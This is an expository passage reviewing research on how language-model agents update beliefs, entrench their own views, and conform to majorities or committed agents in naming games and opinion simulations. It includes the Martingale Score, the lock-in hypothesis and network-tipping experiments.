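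A quarter is more than the 10% in the simplest naming-game theory, whose agents forget quickly, but less than the half at which a player who kept a full count should switch. The experiment didn't test certainty, since the confederates didn't believe in their name and were only following a script. They simply refused to change, and other players lost money whenever they failed to match them. Moscovici's participants lost nothing by continuing to say "blue", which probably explains why a committed third could barely shift the colour people reported, while a committed quarter could overturn a convention.

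## Certainty, revision and influence among language-model agents

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can't give any word a probability of exactly zero, but it can still stick to an answer despite contrary evidence.

### Why positive probabilities don't make a model open-minded

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. Its output layer then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

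P(token i) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

Since e raised to any finite power is positive, every token gets a probability above 0, and so no token gets a probability of 1. (In practice, a computer may round a very small probability down to 0, and many systems discard the least likely tokens before picking one.)

This resembles regularity, but a token's probability is not a credence in a claim. A model playing a flat-earther will give "flat" a high probability, even if it would answer differently outside the role. A positive probability also may not change in response to evidence. If the score for "no" is 20 below the score for "yes", the model outputs "no" about once in 500 million times. If no argument narrows that gap by more than 1 or 2, the model is dogmatic in practice. So is a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 regardless of the evidence in its prompt.

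AIXI's prior is part of its definition, so researchers can prove what would change its behaviour. They can't read a language model's prior from its definition, so they have to present the model with evidence and see how its answers change.

### Updating on a traveller's choices

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated travellers. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which one the traveller prefers. There are only 624 possible travellers, each with different tastes, so it is possible to calculate exactly what an ideal Bayesian would recommend if it started with equal credence in each.

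| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Ideal Bayesian | 58% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the ideal Bayesian's guesses | 57% | 76% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Most of the untrained models hardly improved after the first round, and neither 30 rounds nor instructions to reason step by step helped much. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option.

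The last two rows suggest that Gemma's failure was mostly a lack of skill. Modest extra training made it adapt to the traveller, and the improvement carried over to recommending hotels and shopping online. Gemma learned more from the ideal Bayesian's guesses than from the right answers, although many of those guesses were wrong. In the early rounds, the right answer depends on tastes that nobody could yet have inferred. Qiu and colleagues suggest that copying a good guesser teaches a model to stay uncertain until it has evidence.

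A model could also copy the guesses without having anything like credences. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for credences inside the trained versions of Gemma using linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. From the middle layers onwards, the probes recovered something close to the ideal Bayesian's credences about the traveller's tastes, more accurately in the model trained on guesses than in the one trained on right answers. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either model's accuracy, as one would expect from conditionalization.

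These internal credences also affect what the model recommends, at least in part. When Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted a particular belief about the traveller, the recommendations shifted towards it. Transplanting beliefs from the model trained on guesses made the other model's recommendations more Bayesian, though still less so than the donor's. However, the accuracy of the probed credences in a given case didn't predict how closely the model's choice probabilities matched the ideal ones. The evidence therefore supports a rough internal version of Bayes' rule on a small, tidy problem, but we can infer little from it about how a model would treat a claim repeated thousands of times in its training data.

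### The Martingale Score

On such claims there is usually no ideal Bayesian to compare with, but a rational agent still shouldn't be able to predict which way its credence will move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They took the view a model expressed at the start of its reasoning and the view it expressed later, had another model convert both into numbers from 0 to 1, and fitted the line

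change in credence = M × initial credence + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They measure the score per step of reasoning, so the effect of a small score can add up. If M is 0.1 and a credence of 0.5 does not change on average, a credence of 0.6 will drift to about 0.76 after ten steps, even if the model has learned nothing new.

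He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts of real events, 0.086 for deciding whether a conference should accept a paper, and 0.103 for contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Telling a model to think critically made little difference overall. In forecasting, having two copies of a model argue opposite sides worked better. None of the 18 scores from these debates was distinguishable from zero, and 12 were slightly negative.

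The Martingale Score measures self-reinforcement, as in a trapped prior, but it doesn't detect every kind of stubbornness. An agent that never changes any credence, such as one whose credences are all 0 or 1, would get a perfect score of 0 because its change is zero every time.

Good reasoning could also produce a positive score if a model's opening answers are too close to 0.5, because it would usually move 0.6 towards 0.7 and not back towards 0.5. If that were the cause, higher scores should accompany better forecasts, but He and colleagues found the reverse. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast, which is 0.25 for a model that always answers 50%. Set-ups with a Martingale Score near 0 did slightly better than that, and those around 0.04 did worse. They concede that they haven't demonstrated such a link for conference papers. They also studied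 only how models respond to their own reasoning, not to outside evidence.

### The lock-in hypothesis

A model can also reinforce its own views by way of its users. It learns from what people write, people adopt some of what it tells them, and its successor learns from those people. Two of the researchers behind the Martingale Score studied this loop with others: Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, conjecture that it will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. (This is Tianyi Qiu; Linlu Qiu led the flight experiments.)

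Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and a number of people, all trying to estimate the same quantity.

1. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and tells the AI their current estimate and how precise they think it is.
2. The AI combines these estimates, multiplying each person's claimed precision by a trust factor λ1, and announces the result.
3. Each person combines the announcement with their own measurements, multiplying the AI's claimed precision by a trust factor λ2. They treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes theirs.
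4. The AI then learns from estimates that include its own earlier announcement, and counts the same measurements again.

With n people, each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of an old measurement's echo by n × λ1 × λ2. If this number is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow, so the earliest measurements outweigh all the later ones and the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong value. With 100 people, the number is exactly 1 when both trust factors are 0.1. If both are 0.11, an echo grows by 21% per trip, or about 14,000-fold in 50 trips. If both are 0.09, it shrinks by 19% per trip.

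The group in this model becomes impossible to correct, even though no one starts with a dogmatic prior and everyone keeps taking measurements. This happens because each member mistakes repeated opinions for new evidence, the same error as in persuasion bias, except that here the repetition comes through the AI. The result depends on people never noticing the repetition and never lowering their trust. Qiu and colleagues point out that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, would work against lock-in.

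Qiu and colleagues' empirical evidence is weaker than their theorem. In a simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano held opinions on a topic from ChangeMyView and repeatedly consulted another copy, which summarised the group's opinions and posed as an expert. On one topic, opinions that began in two camps had clustered tightly after 200 rounds. But every agent was the same small model, so its biases may have caused some of the convergence. They also examined real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose over time. Less variety doesn't show that users hold false beliefs, and a new release can change who uses a system and for what.

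### Committed agents and conventions

Researchers can make an agent immovable by scripting its answers, as they did with the human confederates who helped overturn naming conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the naming game with live language models, usually in groups of 24. Each agent saw a record of its last five exchanges and gained points when it chose the same name as its partner. The instructions never mentioned a wider group. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, and groups of each model settled on a shared name without central direction.

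The researchers then added agents that always said a different name. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of such agents needed to overturn the convention in these experiments ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model. The figure for human groups was about 25%.

A threshold of 67% means that even a majority of committed agents could fail to displace the old name, so their numbers alone did not decide the outcome. Ashery and colleagues traced the old name's persistence to a bias that emerges as the agents play. In one case with two names, M and Q, agents showed no clear preference in their first exchange. After one history they chose M 85% of the time, but after the same history with the names swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Such asymmetries made one name "strong", and displacing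 a strong name took more committed agents. The threshold therefore depends on the model's biases as well as on the committed agents' refusal to change.

Critics argued that these behaviours can't be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model reproduces material from its training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that groups developed a collective bias even when their members began without one. This answer is reasonable for collective bias, since the standard naming game contains no such bias for a model to copy, but less persuasive for tipping points, which the published literature describes at length.

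In those groups, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues instead placed 10,000 agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. Running so many live models would have cost too much, so the agents followed policies that earlier work had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. A policy gives the probability that the model will choose each of two words, for every possible memory of five exchanges. On the network where the number of neighbours varied most, about half the agents had four or five neighbours, while the best-connected 2.5%, the hubs, had between 36 and 100.

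They measured the smallest committed share that overturned a convention in at least half of the runs. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from their figures. The number of exchanges an agent takes part in is proportional to its number of neighbours, which averages 55 for hubs and 8.6 across the whole network.

| Position of the committed agents | Median share of the population needed | Their share of all places in exchanges |
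|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | About 16% |
| Random | 16% | About 16% |
| Fewest neighbours | 35% | About 17% |

The medians differ more than tenfold when measured in agents but are nearly the same when measured in exchanges. The committed agents' share of the exchanges seems to be what matters, whether it comes from a few well-connected agents or many poorly connected ones.

Results varied hugely around these medians, depending on the model and the pair of words. In 15 cases, the convention collapsed with no committed agents, and in 27 it survived until at least 95% of the population was committed. The effect of networks also differed between models. With randomly placed agents, the median share needed to overturn GPT-4o's preferred word fell from 17% when any agent could meet any other to 12% when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama, it rose from 24% to 31%.

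### Opinions under majority pressure

Agents in the naming game score points for agreeing, but De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) offered no reward in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They ran groups of 50 live agents, using nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on topics ranging from gun ownership to cats and dogs. At each step, one agent saw a list of the other agents' current opinions and said which opinion it wanted to support. It had no memory, even of its own previous answer.

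One formula described nearly all the results. Let m be the share of agents holding opinion A minus the share holding B, so that m runs from −1 to 1. The chance that an agent chooses A is

P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

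Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, a slight leaning towards A. If everyone currently holds B, each agent has less than a 3% chance of choosing A, so the group stays overwhelmingly in favour of B. If h is 0.4, enough agents switch to A that others follow, and the majority for B collapses. When β is 2, the majority for B can last only if h is below about 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues found that a majority can last against the agents' leaning in over 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

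They then added stubborn agents temporarily. With the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", adding 35 stubborn agents to the 50 ordinary ones shifted Gemma's majority, and the shift remained after they were removed. With renewable and non-renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents also shifted opinion, but the group went back once they were removed. For some other pairs, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough for a lasting shift.

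The influence of a dogmatist can therefore continue after the dogmatist leaves, even in agents with no memory, because each agent responds to a majority that the others maintain. De Marzo and colleagues call the result misalignment, a rather strong term, since they mean only that the group holds the opposite opinion from the one it would have reached from an even split. The set-up also favours conformity, because the agents had no arguments to consider, no earlier opinion to defend, and no new information except the list.

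### Credences in factual claims

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) gave agents claims that were true, false or unsettled, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. He tested eight models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to give its confidence as a two-digit number. He averaged all the possible numbers, weighted by their token probabilities, instead of sampling one answer. Because every digit has some probability, this average can never be exactly 0 or 1.

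In 73,080 exchanges, Dhayalkar showed a model its own earlier confidence and another agent's, then measured its new confidence. DeGroot averaging implies that the new figure should lie between the other two, but often it didn't. When the two agents disagreed substantially, between 5% and 24% of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the other agent's view. Each model also had its own direction of drift. In simulations, groups built from four of the eight models came to believe false claims with confidence, while groups built from the other four rejected them. Model size didn't determine the outcome, since Qwen2.5 7B ended up believing the false claims and the smaller Qwen2.5 3B rejected them.

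Dhayalkar then simulated 10,000 agents for 30 rounds and kept up to 10% of them at a credence of 0.95 in the claim. This moved the average credence by at most 0.15. For comparison, if ordinary agents moved halfway towards whomever they heard, and heard a stubborn agent one time in ten, they would close 5% of the gap to 0.95 each round on average. A group that started at 0.5 would reach about 0.85 after 30 rounds.

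The drift helps explain the difference, because it occurs in every exchange, while an ordinary agent hears a stubborn one only occasionally. On false claims, the average credence of two Llama agents fell by about 0.09 per exchange, whereas the pull of the stubborn agents in the averaging example is only about 0.03 per round at a credence of 0.3.

The stubborn agents' main effect was to prevent agreement. The share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 100% to 0% for Llama and from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5 3B, but only from 100% to 83% for Gemma 3 4B. Part of the drop may come from the definition of consensus, which requires a standard deviation below 0.12. If the stubborn agents are included in that calculation, a group whose other members all agreed on exactly 0.5 would not count as having reached consensus. The definition probably doesn't explain all of Llama's drop, because the claims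 included a true one, and Llama's groups normally end up close to the stubborn agents' view on true claims.

Changing the messages from neutral to assertive wording lowered the groups' final average credence in the claims for seven of the eight models. This doesn't show that assertive agents are less persuasive, because they may be asserting a low credence.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What agents choose | What an agent sees | What produces the answers | Effect of stubborn agents |
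|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | One of two names | Its last five exchanges | Live models | Overturn a convention at 2% to 67% |
| Passaro and colleagues | One of two words | Its last five exchanges | Extracted policies | Median threshold of 3%, 16% or 35%, depending on position |
| De Marzo and colleagues | One of two opinions | Everyone's current opinion | Live models | A lasting shift for some pairs, a temporary one for others |
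| Dhayalkar | A credence in a claim | Its own last credence and one other agent's | Fitted update rules | Move the average by at most 0.15 and reduce agreement |

The results differ partly because the agents face different kinds of questions. In the naming game, the only goal is to match other agents' choices, so a model that follows committed agents may be playing sensibly. On a factual claim, the model already has an answer from training and tends to return to it, whether it is right or wrong. De Marzo's opinion pairs fall in between. When the model strongly favors one opinion, as on energy, its groups recover much as Dhayalkar's resist. When it has only a slight preference, they behave more like groups in the naming game.

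How much each agent sees also matters. De Marzo's agents see the whole majority at once, which makes its influence as strong as possible, whereas Dhayalkar's hear from one agent per round. The shares of stubborn agents aren't directly comparable either, because De Marzo and colleagues calculate theirs relative to the number of ordinary agents. Their group of 35 stubborn and 50 ordinary agents is 41% stubborn.

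The two papers from October 2026 report more similar findings about networks than their titles suggest. Passaro and colleagues found that when no agents were committed, the network rarely changed which word a population chose. The same word won in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair. The network mainly affected how quickly the agents agreed and how many committed agents it took to overturn the result. Dhayalkar likewise found that the model determines where a group ends up and that the connections between agents have almost no effect. He didn't report what happens when stubborn agents occupy the hubs.

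The simulations with 10,000 agents also use stand-ins for the models. Earlier work found that the extracted policies behaved much like live models. Dhayalkar's fitted rules predicted how live groups of 12 behaved better than DeGroot averaging did, but those groups contained no stubborn agents, so nobody has checked his result about stubbornness on live models.

None of the four experiments let an agent recognise a dogmatist, so the agents couldn't discount one as an informed Bayesian would. Ashery's agents never learned who their partners were, De Marzo's agents got new names at every step, and the policies and fitted rules don't include the speaker's identity. The experiments measure how scripted repetition affects listeners who can't identify its source, so they leave open whether a language model would still conform if it knew the speaker was a dogmatist.

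Agents in real use often have much more information than a single name or percentage. Passaro and colleagues mention about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. The models in these experiments are also smaller or older than the strongest of 2026, and it isn't clear how greater ability would change the results. De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, which could make lasting shifts more common. But a more capable model might also be better at detecting a neighbour that never changes its answer.
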